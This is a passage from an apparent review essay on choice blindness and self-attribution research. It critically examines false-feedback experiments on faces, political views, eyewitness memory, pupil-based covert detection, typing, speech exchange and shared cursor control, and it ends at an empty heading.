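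To avoid this problem, Taya and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore finish all their choices before rating any faces. Each person chose one woman's face from each of twenty pairs on a computer. On ten trials they typed a reason for their choice while looking at a face, but on five of those trials the face shown was the one they had rejected. About six minutes later, they rated every face separately and in random order. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online an average of 16 days later.

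The researchers put each person's ratings on a common scale, measured in standard deviations. They then subtracted the score of the rejected face from the score of the face the person had originally chosen.

| Type of trial | Lead of the chosen face, same day | Lead about 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only, no reasons | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Reasons for the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Reasons for the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

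On the first day, giving reasons for a real choice increased the chosen face's lead, and giving reasons for a swapped one reduced it. Even after a swap, people on average still preferred the face they had first picked. By the second rating, the three types of trial no longer differed.

Taya and colleagues take this to mean that the effect fades within two weeks. However, they told the participants about the trick at the end of the first day. When the participants rated the faces again, they knew that the computer had sometimes shown them the wrong one, and knowing this may have undone an effect that would otherwise have lasted.

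Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people in Lund to mark their views on twelve political statements on a tablet. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, which participants learned only at the end of the study. The experimenter went through four answers with each participant, including the two altered ones. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. When they rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later, their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there after about a week. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result.

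Most people would not keep up a pretence for an experimenter for a week, although some may have remembered what they had said and wanted to be consistent. Changes in political views may also last longer than changes in preferences for faces, because a person who has thought of an argument for lower taxes can use it again, unlike a remark about a stranger's hair. But the two experiments also differed in the length of the delay and in when participants were told about the trick, so comparing them does not show whether the subject matter made the difference.

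### False answers about a crime

Eyewitness experiments test whether a false record can also change what people remember. Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Participants then marked how far they agreed with statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses". The researchers altered three of each participant's answers, discussed the altered answers with the participant, and then gave the participant a new questionnaire about the film.

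The researchers excluded eight people who suspected manipulation. The remaining participants had accepted 39 per cent of the altered answers. When the new questionnaire asked about these details, 68 per cent of the responses had changed in the false direction. Only 19 per cent of responses changed where the researchers had left the first answer alone.

The 68 per cent includes people who had given a definite answer and now said "Don't know", which the researchers counted as a move towards the false answer, so it is not a count of false memories. There was also no delay, so participants may have been repeating what they had just told the experimenter. People probably accepted altered answers most readily for details they were unsure of, and those are the answers they would be most likely to change anyway.

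Stille and colleagues also describe two sets of experiments with police-style line-ups, in which witnesses pick a culprit from photographs. Sagana and colleagues misled witnesses about whom they had picked and asked them to choose again 24 hours later. Only two of 37 chose someone different, and neither chose the person they had been told they had picked. But hardly any of these witnesses had accepted the false choice to begin with, so there was little effect that could last. In an online experiment by Cochran and colleagues, 54 per cent of those who missed the swap later changed their choice of suspect. Of those who changed, 57 per cent did so in line with the false record, which is about 31 per cent of everyone who had missed the swap.

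### Record, reasons or forgetting

Suppose a voter who opposed a higher petrol tax sees a form that says she supported it, and a week later she does support it. She may have accepted the form as a record of what she thinks. *Depolarizing American voters* offers a similar explanation for its finding that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". The researchers believe that participants interpret their own survey answers and infer the reasons behind them.

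Or she may have persuaded herself with the arguments she had to think of when the experimenter asked why she supported the tax. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King, in which people who argued for a prediction were more likely to come to accept it than people who did not. Those participants knew they were playing a role, so people can change their minds by arguing for a view without any false belief about what they thought before.

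Taya and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because their participants gave reasons after every swap. Strandberg and colleagues could separate them because they asked only half of their participants for reasons. The other half read each statement aloud and said where their answer stood on the scale. Participants who weren't asked for reasons still changed their views, but those who gave reasons shifted considerably more.

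The comparison is imperfect because people in the group that was not asked for reasons may have thought of some silently, and those who gave reasons spent longer on each statement. Other research cited by Strandberg and colleagues suggests that thinking about something for longer can itself make attitudes more extreme. One could ask another group to argue for the same views while knowing that the views were not their own. If that group's attitudes changed just as much, the false record would matter only because it gets people to argue.

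Forgetting could also look like a change of mind. A person who has forgotten that she answered 95 may answer 70 the next time, and if the false answer was 30, she will seem to have moved towards it. To rule this out, researchers need to choose at random which answers to alter, then compare altered and unaltered answers after the same delay. Strandberg and colleagues chose at random which of their main statements to alter. Counting every altered answer, including those the person rejected, also helps, because the accepted ones may be those she was least sure of.

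Forgetting might still add to the effect of the false record. After a week, the voter may remember only the false answer and repeat it because she takes it to be her settled view. To find out, researchers could ask her what she thinks of the tax now and what she answered the first time. If she correctly recalls opposing it but now supports it, she has changed her mind and knows it. If she says she supported it all along, the false record has also changed her account of her past.

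## Do people fail to notice the swap, or notice and say nothing?

A woman picks one of two photographs on a computer, and the screen then shows her the other one as if she had chosen it. Asked why she chose it, she says she likes the light on the water. At least four things could explain why she doesn't object.

If she did not notice the swap, the photograph should not surprise her, and she should do little better than guess when later asked which of her choices the computer swapped.

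A participant who doesn't mention the swap may have noticed it and said nothing, perhaps because she doesn't want to accuse the experimenter of anything or assumes the swap is part of the test. If so, she should be surprised, remember the swap and be able to say why she kept quiet.

A participant may have noticed that the photograph is not the one she meant to choose and assumed that she pressed the wrong key. She should be surprised in this case too. But few people would believe that they had pressed the wrong key eight times in one sitting, so she should start to object if the swaps continue.

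Or she may have changed her mind. When she looks at the photograph again, she likes it at least as much as the other, and she explains what she likes about it now. This should happen mostly when she found it hard to choose, and she may or may not realise that she has switched.

If a participant notices the swap but hides that she noticed, or blames it on her own mistake, that is covert detection. Any reason she then makes up for the choice is insincere, so it is not a confabulation.

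A participant's later preferences don't show whether she noticed the swap. Johansson and colleagues found that participants' preferences later shifted towards the faces they had rejected, but one would expect this shift both from people who never noticed the swap and from people who knowingly changed their minds. Researchers need a sign of noticing that does not depend on the participant speaking up.

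### Measuring surprise

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for such a sign in people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them. In the first of two experiments, 41 people saw thirty pairs of colour photographs on a computer and pressed a key to pick the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography competition.

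On sixteen of the trials, participants also rated the photograph they had picked and their confidence in the choice. They then looked at a cross for two and a half seconds, saw a photograph for five seconds and explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of these trials, the computer showed the photograph they had rejected. An experimenter was in the room throughout, but nobody had told the participants to report anything odd.

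An eye tracker measured one pupil while the photograph was on the screen, before the participant began to explain the choice. Pupils also respond to light, so the researchers matched the photographs for brightness and contrast. They compared pupil size after a swap with that when the screen showed the participant's real choice.

At the end, the researchers revealed the swaps and gave each participant a sheet showing all thirty pairs in a new order. Participants marked the pairs they thought the computer had swapped. The second experiment used much the same procedure with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

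| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated trials | 328 | 184 |
| Participant reported the swap at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Participant identified the swap afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Participant did neither | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| Unreported swaps that the participant identified afterwards | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

The reporting and identification percentages overlap because people often objected to a swap and then also marked it on the sheet. The last row leaves out a few trials in which the participant's remarks were ambiguous.

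With the photographs, participants later identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Ten of the 41 participants objected to the first swap, but 31 marked it on the sheet. Another ten never objected to anything, yet they marked an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. On average, participants wrongly marked fewer than one unswapped pair each, so they were not marking pairs at random.

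Pupil size followed a similar pattern. On a standardised scale, pupils were 0.65 units wider when people reported a swap than when they saw their real choice, and 0.53 units wider when people identified the swap only afterwards. When people did neither, the difference was 0.25 units, which could be due to chance. There were only 16 such trials, too few to show whether the pupils had widened. In their abstract, Grassi and colleagues nevertheless write that pupils widened on all trials with a swap, whether or not people reported it.

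### Why people kept quiet

Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Thirteen people who had objected to only some swaps explained why they had let the rest pass, and they could give more than one reason. Eleven thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven suspected an error in the experiment.

Some participants revealed during the experiment that they had noticed an earlier swap without mentioning it. At the second swap, one of them told the experimenter, "this is the second time I've seen a picture that I did not select". Another was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and said something like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for choosing the photograph.

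People reported more swaps as the experiment went on, as one would expect if they at first blamed themselves. They were also more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Confidence had less effect on whether they could identify the swap afterwards, which suggests that they noticed some swaps of choices they were unsure about but did not think them worth mentioning.

A few remarks are consistent with a change of mind. One participant said that both pictures looked similar, "but then this one - it looks more vivid", and later correctly identified the swap. However, in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, most responses after an undetected swap still matched the original preference, so changes of mind probably explain a minority of cases, at least for investments and pensions.

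The researchers had also promised about half of the participants a better chance in a prize draw for each correct answer. This made no clear difference to how many swaps people reported, though both groups said they were highly motivated anyway.

### Weaker results for faces

With faces, people identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported earlier. They also wrongly marked about 9 per cent of the pairs the computer had not swapped. If they guessed at the same rate on unreported swaps, guessing would account for about six of the 20 they identified.

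But the sheet is a poor test of whether people noticed a swap between faces. Participants failed to mark almost half of the swaps they had objected to out loud. They had noticed those swaps and then forgotten which faces were involved, so they may also have noticed and forgotten some of the 48 swaps that they neither reported nor identified.

Pupil size gives this idea some support, because pupils widened about as much on those 48 trials as on the trials people reported. If pupil size measures conscious surprise, people noticed many of these swaps and forgot them within minutes. But pupils also widen with mental effort, and a brain might respond to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of, so the widening alone doesn't show that people noticed the swaps.

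A change in pupil size after a swap may not mean that the person noticed it. The face that appears is always the one she liked less, and she may have spent less time looking at it while choosing. Either could affect her pupils. To check, researchers could show people the rejected face and tell them it is the one they rejected.

Grassi and colleagues also used pupil size to guess, trial by trial, whether the computer had swapped the picture. They were right 66 per cent of the time with photographs and 61 per cent with faces. Pupil size did not help them predict whether the person would report a swap.

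### Is the evidence conclusive?

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection "conclusive", which is fair if the claim is only that some people notice a swap and say nothing. Participants reported doing this, some of them before anyone had told them about the swaps, and the pupil measurements and memory sheet results are consistent with their reports.

The experiments do not support the abstract's stronger claim that the results suggest "no failure of detection". Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that people covertly detected 65.5 per cent of the swaps they did not report, but 115 of these 135 cases come from the colour photographs. The paper also states that up to 80 per cent of participants in the first experiment showed covert detection, a figure that includes everyone who let even one swap pass.

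Identifying a swap afterwards does not prove that the person noticed it at the time. Suppose the sheet shows a harbour next to a forest road. A participant remembers talking about the harbour, sees that she much prefers the forest, and has just learned that the computer swapped some of her choices. She can work out that this was one of them. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. This inference would be much easier with harbours and forests than with thirty pairs of unfamiliar faces, so it could also explain why the two experiments had such different results.

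What people say after learning about the trick is even weaker evidence. In the experiment with faces, 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps when asked, before they were told, whether anything had seemed special. Once they knew, all 22 who answered said they had noticed. Some may have kept quiet at first because they thought the swaps were part of the experiment, as the researchers suggest, but others may have claimed to have noticed to avoid looking foolish.

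The design also made people more likely to notice, because the computer swapped half of the choices they had to explain, and anyone who caught one swap had reason to watch for the next. In the 2005 experiment, participants saw only three swaps, and afterwards they identified at most about 15 per cent of the ones they had not already reported.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to card tricks. Someone at a computer can easily believe that she hit the wrong key or that the program has a bug, but someone who points at a photograph and watches the experimenter slide it towards her has no such explanation. Grassi and colleagues agree that people's reasons for silence would differ, but see no reason why people should notice the swap and say nothing only at computers. They suggest that a good trick may persuade people that they have misremembered their choice, because the alternative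 is to believe that a card has changed in front of them. Such people would have noticed the conflict and then sincerely given up the correct answer.

### Earlier evidence from pupils and brains

Researchers at Lund University, where Johansson and Hall work, had already used measurements of people's pupils to argue the opposite. Pärnamets's doctoral thesis, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (2015), describes an experiment in which 76 people chose between faces on a computer. They then indicated which of six facial features had mattered most, or picked a seventh option to say that they preferred the other face. The computer swapped eight of each person's 36 choices, and participants detected 59 per cent of the swaps.

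When participants detected a swap, their pupils were wider, they responded faster, and they spent less time looking at the face than when they missed one. Pärnamets argues that these differences help rule out the idea that people notice the swap and play along, since their eyes should then behave much the same whether or not they object.

However, the more important comparison is between missed swaps and ordinary trials, and researchers disagree about what it shows. According to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 preprint by Pärnamets and colleagues found that pupils widened on missed swaps too. Pärnamets and colleagues attributed this to mental effort without awareness, whereas Grassi and colleagues think people had noticed some of the swaps counted as missed. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, describes the same preprint as finding very little difference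 between missed swaps and ordinary trials, and as clear evidence against covert detection. If even a small difference exists, Grassi and colleagues' explanation could account for it, because averaging a few trials on which people were surprised with many on which they were not would give a small increase in pupil size.

Vogel's doctoral thesis, also from Lund, includes a brain-imaging study in which 57 people did a similar face task. When they detected a swap, activity rose in regions that other studies link to monitoring rewards, predicting sensations and reasoning. When they missed one, activity did not rise anywhere and fell in several regions towards the back of the brain.

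Grassi and colleagues cite this study as showing that manipulated trials activate regions involved in surprise. But Vogel's summary reports this activity only for the swaps people detected. If participants had noticed most of the other swaps and hidden it, we would expect some of the same activity on those trials. Its absence is evidence against participants often hiding what they noticed in the scanner, though it doesn't rule out a few cases, because brain scans can miss weak or occasional responses.

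Vogel also compared brain activity when people silently explained a missed swap and when they explained a real choice. Explaining a missed swap produced more activity in regions involved in understanding other people's minds, and in regions linked to checking memories and controlling thought. Vogel suggests that the brain may be dealing with a mismatch between a true memory of the choice and a false belief about it. But someone who knew about the swap and was inventing an explanation would also have to keep both faces in mind, so the result also fits people noticing the swap and saying nothing.

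### People who know about the swaps

The simplest way to remove people's reasons for staying silent is to ask them to catch the swaps. Vogel ran an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and each had eight of their choices swapped. Half were warned about the swaps and asked to detect them. They still missed 24 per cent, while those who weren't warned missed 58 per cent.

People who are trying to catch swaps have no reason to hide one, so in most of those cases they must have failed to notice. People who weren't warned presumably check less carefully, so they probably also failed to notice at least 24 per cent of the swaps. The other 34 percentage points could include swaps that they noticed but didn't report, and swaps that they would have noticed if they had been checking.

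People who miss a swap despite being warned and trying to catch it may have forgotten their choice, or never had a clear memory of it. Grassi and colleagues note that people are remarkably bad at recognising unfamiliar faces, and they cite an experiment in which children who chose between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85 per cent of the swaps.

### Missing a change without forgetting

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) argue in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* that forgetting is not the whole explanation. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic twenty women's faces looked, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, the computer showed the face again with the rating beside it. Participants had to write down their reasons for ten of the ratings, three of which the computer had changed by three points, so that a 7 became a 4.

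Participants objected to 40.5 per cent of the altered ratings and missed the rest. (The abstract gives 41 per cent as the share they missed, but the results show it is the share they detected.) After filling in some questionnaires, they learned that the computer had altered some of their ratings, but not which ones. They then saw the ten faces again and tried to recall their original ratings.

Only 2.7 per cent of their recalled ratings matched the altered rating. The original was matched exactly by 46.6 per cent, about the same as for unaltered ratings, and 84.5 per cent came within a point of it. People who had missed a change did not recall their original rating significantly less accurately than people who had caught it. The false ratings did affect recall, which tended to shift slightly in the direction of the change.

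The paper's title oddly describes impaired memory as not sufficient for choice blindness. If people can miss a change and still remember their original answer, then impaired memory is not *necessary* for choice blindness. Showing that it is not sufficient would require finding people who had forgotten their answer and still caught the change.

Participants may also have repeated their original answers without remembering them. A person who gives a face 7 because she finds it rather friendly may find it just as friendly ten minutes later and give it 7 again. Sagana and colleagues think this unlikely because, in earlier studies, people who judged something afresh shifted towards the false answer. But the participants in this study did shift a little, so the argument is not strong.

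Participants at first let most of the false ratings stand, perhaps because they never compared the number on the screen with their own view, or perhaps because they compared the two and trusted the screen. In either case, most could produce something close to their original answer once they knew the computer's version was unreliable.

### When it makes sense to trust the record

Someone who remembers her choice correctly can still reasonably trust the screen, because she cannot tell by introspection that her memory is correct this time. She knows only that it conflicts with the record, and she has to decide which is wrong.

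The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from an experiment. Suppose there are two options, and a person's memory of which one she chose is right with probability r. Before she sees the record, the probability that someone has swapped it is s. Her memory can then conflict with the record in two ways. Either there was a swap and her memory is right, which has probability sr, or there was no swap and her memory is wrong, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − r). So when they conflict, the odds that there was a swap are

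sr / ((1 − s)(1 − r)).

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

| Chance of a swap beforehand (s) | Reliability of memory (r) | Chance of a swap, given a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | about 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.999 | about 9% |
| 8 in 30 | 0.9 | about 77% |

Someone who remembers choosing a different photograph from the one she is handed should conclude that her memory is wrong if she thinks swaps are very rare. This holds even if her memory is right 999 times out of a thousand, because it still fails more often than anyone swaps a photograph. She would be mistaken in the experiment, but the same reasoning would serve her well almost everywhere else.

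The last row uses the rate at which Grassi and colleagues swapped pictures, eight in thirty trials. Someone who knew that rate should trust her memory over the screen. Participants did not know it, but they could learn from experience. A person whose memory is right nine times out of ten should expect one or two conflicts in sixteen trials without a swap, so the first conflict is no cause for suspicion. By the sixth conflict, misremembering is no longer a good explanation. This fits the finding that people objected more often as the swaps went on and when they had been confident in their choice.

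The illustration applies only to people who notice a conflict. It also treats memory as either right or wrong, but a person may have only a faint sense that she preferred the other face. And it describes what she should conclude, which may not be how people reason.

Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, similarly suggest that choice blindness occurs when people's belief that the record is reliable overrides signs that something is wrong. In the online experiment, people who had not been warned were less likely to detect the first swap when it came later, perhaps because each trial without a swap had given them more reason to trust the computer.

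People may also use evidence other than their memory of a face to decide whether it is the one they chose. In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials the computer forced the cursor towards the other face, but then showed them the one they had wanted. They rejected that face 59 per cent of the time, with high confidence. They seem to have reasoned that a cursor that went to the wrong place must have produced the wrong face. An objection is therefore not always evidence that someone remembers which face she preferred.

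If people weigh the record against their memory, they should object more often when they have reason to doubt the record. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. They had 77 students each make fifteen choices between faces, and three of each student's choices were swapped. Shortly after the first swap, some students saw a fake Windows error message and went to ask for help. An actor playing a researcher either confidently fixed the problem or admitted that he lacked the skills to fix it. A control group saw no error.

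Before the error, between 11 and 15 per cent of each of the three groups reported the swap. At the next swap, 44 per cent of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of the control group. By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

All three groups rejected fewer than 5 per cent of the faces they really had chosen, so the students did not simply become more willing to complain about everything. But they may have begun to check the faces more carefully, or felt freer to mention swaps that they would otherwise have blamed on themselves. Marchant and colleagues recorded only whether a student pressed the button marked "I chose the other card", so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

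## Do people also claim movements and words they did not produce?

In a choice blindness experiment, people are asked about a choice they have already made, so a wrong answer may only show that they have forgotten it. Other researchers interfere while the person is still acting. They bend the line she sees herself drawing, change the letters that appear as she types, or replace the word she hears herself say, and then ask her almost at once what she did.

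### Drawing a straight line with a slanted movement

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people to draw lines straight ahead of them on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a line projected from a computer screen. This line matched the path of the stylus on normal trials, but on the others the computer turned it left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees.

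If the computer turned the line 10 degrees to the right, participants had to move their hand 10 degrees to the left to make the line look straight, which over 20 centimetres would take it about 3.5 centimetres to the side. They consistently made this correction. But when the researchers asked after each trial which way their hand had gone, participants grossly underestimated the angle, and nine of the thirteen got the direction wrong.

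They might have felt the movement correctly but found it hard to describe, so in a second session they showed its direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed. They again did poorly.

Fourneret and Jeannerod suggest that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. The results do not establish this, because someone who underestimates an angle may still feel part of it. The mirror also gave participants strong evidence that their hand had gone straight. The experiment shows that when the sight of the line conflicts with the feeling of the movement, people rely mostly on sight.

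Whether people notice a discrepancy also depends on its size. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* describes a tracking task in which the researchers rotated the visual feedback by 20 or 60 degrees. People could not tell the 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although it changed the direction of their movements and made them less accurate. They did notice the 60-degree rotation.

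The mirror experiment does not show where the wrong reports came from. A participant meant to draw a straight line and also saw one, so she could have based her report on her intention or on what she saw. To find out which, researchers need a case where what a person sees conflicts with what she meant to do.

### Typing errors that appear and disappear

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) had skilled typists type words on a computer that sometimes changed what appeared on the screen, either inserting errors into correctly typed words or correcting the typists' errors. When asked about their performance, the typists tended to take the blame for the inserted errors and the credit for the corrections.

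The corrected errors are ambiguous in the same way as the straight line, because the typist both meant to type the right word and saw it. The inserted errors are not ambiguous, because she meant to type the right word and her fingers typed it, which leaves only the screen to make her think she had made a mistake.

Logan and Crump found that typists' speed depended on the keys they hit rather than what appeared on the screen. Typists usually slow down after hitting a wrong key. They did so even when the computer had corrected the error and the word on the screen looked fine, but not when the computer had inserted an error.

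In Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, Logan suggests that error correction involves a lower system that does the work and a higher one that assigns credit and blame. On this view, the lower system registers the wrong keystroke, but the typist's report depends on the higher system, which relies on the screen.

The slowing is good evidence that typing depends on information the typist does not report, but it doesn't show that she knew about the error in any ordinary sense. Some of the delay might also be mechanical, since a finger that has hit the wrong key may take longer to reach the next one.

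There is other evidence that typists cannot easily report the key locations their fingers use. *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) describes an experiment in which skilled typists judged the direction of one letter from another on a standard keyboard. Some had to imagine the keyboard, some could look at it, and some typed the two letters before answering. Those who only imagined it made larger errors and took longer than the other two groups. Typing the letters helped about as much as looking at the keyboard, which suggests that typists can learn where the keys are from their own movements.

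The typists' mistaken reports are understandable, because typists normally check whether they have typed a word correctly by looking at the screen, and outside such experiments the screen almost always shows what they typed.

### Saying one word and hearing another

Speech is harder to alter than text, because the false word has to arrive as the speaker says the real one. In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (2014), Lind, Hall and colleagues did this during a Stroop test. People see the names of colours printed in other colours and have to name the colour of the print. If the word "green" appears in grey, the correct answer is "grey". The test is difficult because people read the word automatically and have to stop themselves saying it.

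The researchers analysed data from 78 Swedish speakers, who each went through 250 words in about ten minutes. Participants wore a headset that muffled outside sound and played their own voice back to them slightly louder than normal. An experimenter in a hidden control room recorded them saying "grey" and "green", which sound alike in Swedish (*grå* and *grön*). On four trials, when a participant said one of these words, the system muted her voice in the headset and played her recording of the other. The word she heard was always the one spelled out on the screen, which people tend to say by mistake in this test.

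The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. It also appeared after four ordinary trials, and participants answered correctly on those 99.4 per cent of the time.

Lind and colleagues interviewed everyone afterwards and counted detections generously. They included people who had only seemed vaguely confused about what they had said, and people who did not claim to have noticed anything odd until they heard how the trick worked. Even so, participants detected only 32 per cent of the 92 exchanges with good timing, and hardly any of those with certainty. They detected about 56 per cent of the 63 exchanges with worse timing.

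That left 91 undetected exchanges, which Lind and colleagues divided by how the participant responded.

| Response to an undetected exchange | Trials |
|---|---|
| Answered with the word she had heard | 35 |
| Corrected herself unprompted, for example "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Answered with the word she had really said, but later described this as correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Answered with the word she had really said, and it was unclear what she believed | 14 |

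The researchers conclude that participants accepted the false word as their own in 85 per cent of these trials, the total of the first three rows of the table. The third row is the weakest evidence, because those participants gave the right answer at the time, and only the interview suggests they thought they had made a mistake. Without that row, the figure is 55 per cent.

Someone who says "I mean grey" still knows what she meant to say and is wrong only about which word she spoke. The same may be true of many who answered "green", since Lind and colleagues interpret that answer as admitting an error on the test. These speakers seem to have used their hearing to find out what they had said, but many evidently did not need it to know what they had meant.

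That is less than the paper's title claims. Lind and colleagues argue that speakers often start with only a rough idea of what they want to say and work out what they mean partly by listening to themselves. They expect this to happen more in conversation, where there is seldom one correct thing to say. They may be right, but a Stroop test can't show it, because the colour on the screen already determined what the participant should say.

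### Disagreement over the speech experiment

Sophie Meekings and colleagues (2015) objected that participants had detected about 73 per cent of the exchanges. If people usually notice that the word they hear is wrong, they must have another way of knowing what they said, so hearing is unlikely to be their main source of that knowledge.

The two teams disagree about which trials to count. Of the 284 exchanges that worked, Lind and colleagues discarded the 129 that followed a participant's first detection, as Johansson and colleagues did in their corrected figures for the photographs. The higher figure seems to include all 129 as detections, along with the 14 unclear trials, since participants accepted 77 exchanges, or 27 per cent of the 284. Lind and colleagues (2015) reply in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that the experiment was about how people normally monitor their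 speech, not how well they can do it once they are on the alert.

Counting only each participant's first exchange avoids the problem. Participants detected 38 per cent of these exchanges, half of which were badly timed. So most people missed the change when they had no reason to expect one, but a large minority caught it, which suggests that they had other evidence of what they had said.

Meekings and colleagues also doubted that participants heard the false word as they normally hear themselves. Speakers hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull and feel their mouth move, and the headset blocked neither. The recording might therefore have acted as a distraction, and a stranger's voice might have worked just as well. The critics wanted a comparison in which participants heard somebody else.

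Lind and colleagues reply that it does not matter whose voice the speakers heard. If speakers accepted a plausible word in another voice, that would support the idea that they work out what they said from whatever evidence they have. This is a fair defence of their theory, but hearing a word while speaking might instead distract a speaker and disrupt her memory of what she said, without serving as evidence about it. Playing the false word in an obviously different voice would help distinguish these explanations.

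The last objection is that, in the Stroop test, reading the printed word prepares participants to say it, and suppressing it takes effort they might otherwise spend monitoring their speech. Lind and colleagues think the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because participants are trying to avoid errors, can remember the colour and know that they nearly always answer correctly.

Both points have some force. The participant had good evidence of the correct answer, but the false word was also the mistake she was most likely to make. Lind and colleagues accept that the trick has limits, and would not expect someone naming a picture of a cat to believe she had said "mat", for example. Their results apply to words that the speaker could believably have said by mistake.

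### Someone else's movement

The typists and speakers had acted themselves, but Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) tested whether people would also feel they had intended a movement that someone else had controlled.

The researchers seated each of 51 students opposite an accomplice posing as a second participant. Both rested their fingertips on a small board on top of a computer mouse, like players at a Ouija board, and moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty small objects. About every thirty seconds, music in the student's headphones signaled that it was time to stop the cursor. The student then marked a point on a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers scored the mark's position from 0 to 100.

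The headphones also played words, supposedly as a distraction. The accomplice let the student choose where to stop on most trials, but on four forced the cursor to stop at a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Students gave the forced stops an average score of 52, and *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* notes that this rose to only 56 when they were free to stop the cursor themselves. Scores for forced stops were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just after.

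Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer they willed an action when three conditions hold. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* summarises these as priority (the thought comes before the action), consistency (the thought fits the action) and exclusivity (nothing else is a likelier cause). Wegner and Wheatley call the experience of conscious will an illusion, like a magic trick in which the audience sees an apparent cause and misses the real one.

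The study has little data for such a large claim. The accomplice could not always force the cursor to the right object, so only 27 to 40 students had a usable result for each timing, and only eight had one for all four. The effect of timing was only just statistically significant.

A score of 52 is also hard to interpret. Even the lowest score means the student allowed the stop, and she had her fingers on the board throughout. Loehr (2022), in *The Sense of Agency in Joint Action*, points out that someone moving a couch with a friend can feel that she is moving the couch, or only her end of it. A middling score might reflect the student's sense of her own part in a shared action. Reimer, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, reinterprets the results in a similar way.

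The student may even have wanted the cursor to stop at the swan. In interviews, participants often said they had searched the picture for the objects they heard named. If she had just found the swan when the cursor stopped there, it would be natural to say she had partly intended the stop.

Wegner and Wheatley checked whether the words influenced where students steered. When students were free to stop anywhere, the cursor ended up an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object when they had heard it named, and 7.83 centimetres from it when they had heard an unrelated word. The difference could easily be due to chance. But students could still have resisted less, or helped a little, once the accomplice was pulling the cursor towards the named object.

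Later experiments found similar effects. Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner had people try to stop a square moving on a screen, though the computer might also have stopped it. People felt more responsible for the stop if the researchers had primed them beforehand with the position where the square stopped. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* describes an experiment in which people reported a sense of control over somebody else's arm movements after hearing or seeing cues that matched the movements. These studies support the idea that a well-timed thought can strengthen the feeling of having acted, but neither directly repeats the shared-mouse experiment. A feeling of control is also weaker than a belief, since someone can feel control over an arm she knows is not hers.

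### Checking feedback against a prediction

Psychologists have two main explanations of how people come to feel that they did something. On the comparator account, when a person reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will look and feel like. It then compares this prediction with the signals from her eyes, skin and joints. The movement feels like her own if they match, while a mismatch prompts a correction or suggests that something else interfered.

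There is good evidence that speakers make such predictions. Lind and colleagues cite experiments in which speakers heard their voice at an altered pitch and compensated by shifting their pitch the other way. Other studies found that the part of the brain that processes sound responds less when speakers hear their own voice normally than when they hear a distorted version, as one would expect if the brain had predicted the normal sound.

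The comparator account easily explains why people corrected the slanted line and why typists slowed down after they actually hit the wrong key. It can also explain why people know so little about their corrections. According to one version of the account, while an action is succeeding, a person is aware mainly of the result she expected and hardly notices the signals used to correct it.

Lind and colleagues argue that the account fails for their own experiment. If the brain predicts the sound of "grey" but "green" arrives instead, the speaker should notice at once that something is wrong. But many speakers did notice. They heard a word they had not meant to say and concluded that they had made a slip.

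A speaker could compare the word she hears with the one she meant to say, or with the one her mouth has just produced. A slip of the tongue would match what her mouth produced but not what she meant to say. A word inserted by an experimenter would match neither, so the second comparison should have revealed that the voice was not hers at that moment. If her brain made that comparison, proponents of the comparator account need to explain why the result did not affect what she said.

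It also cannot easily explain the shared cursor result. The student's commands to her own hand could not have predicted where the accomplice would stop, yet hearing "swan" just beforehand raised her score. Wegner's account explains this better, but *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* points out that an inference made after the event cannot easily explain effects such as the brain's weaker response to sensations that a person causes herself. Knoblich and Repp (2009) also find Wegner too pessimistic about whether the brain has mechanisms that accurately track what a person has caused.

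### Combining several sources of evidence

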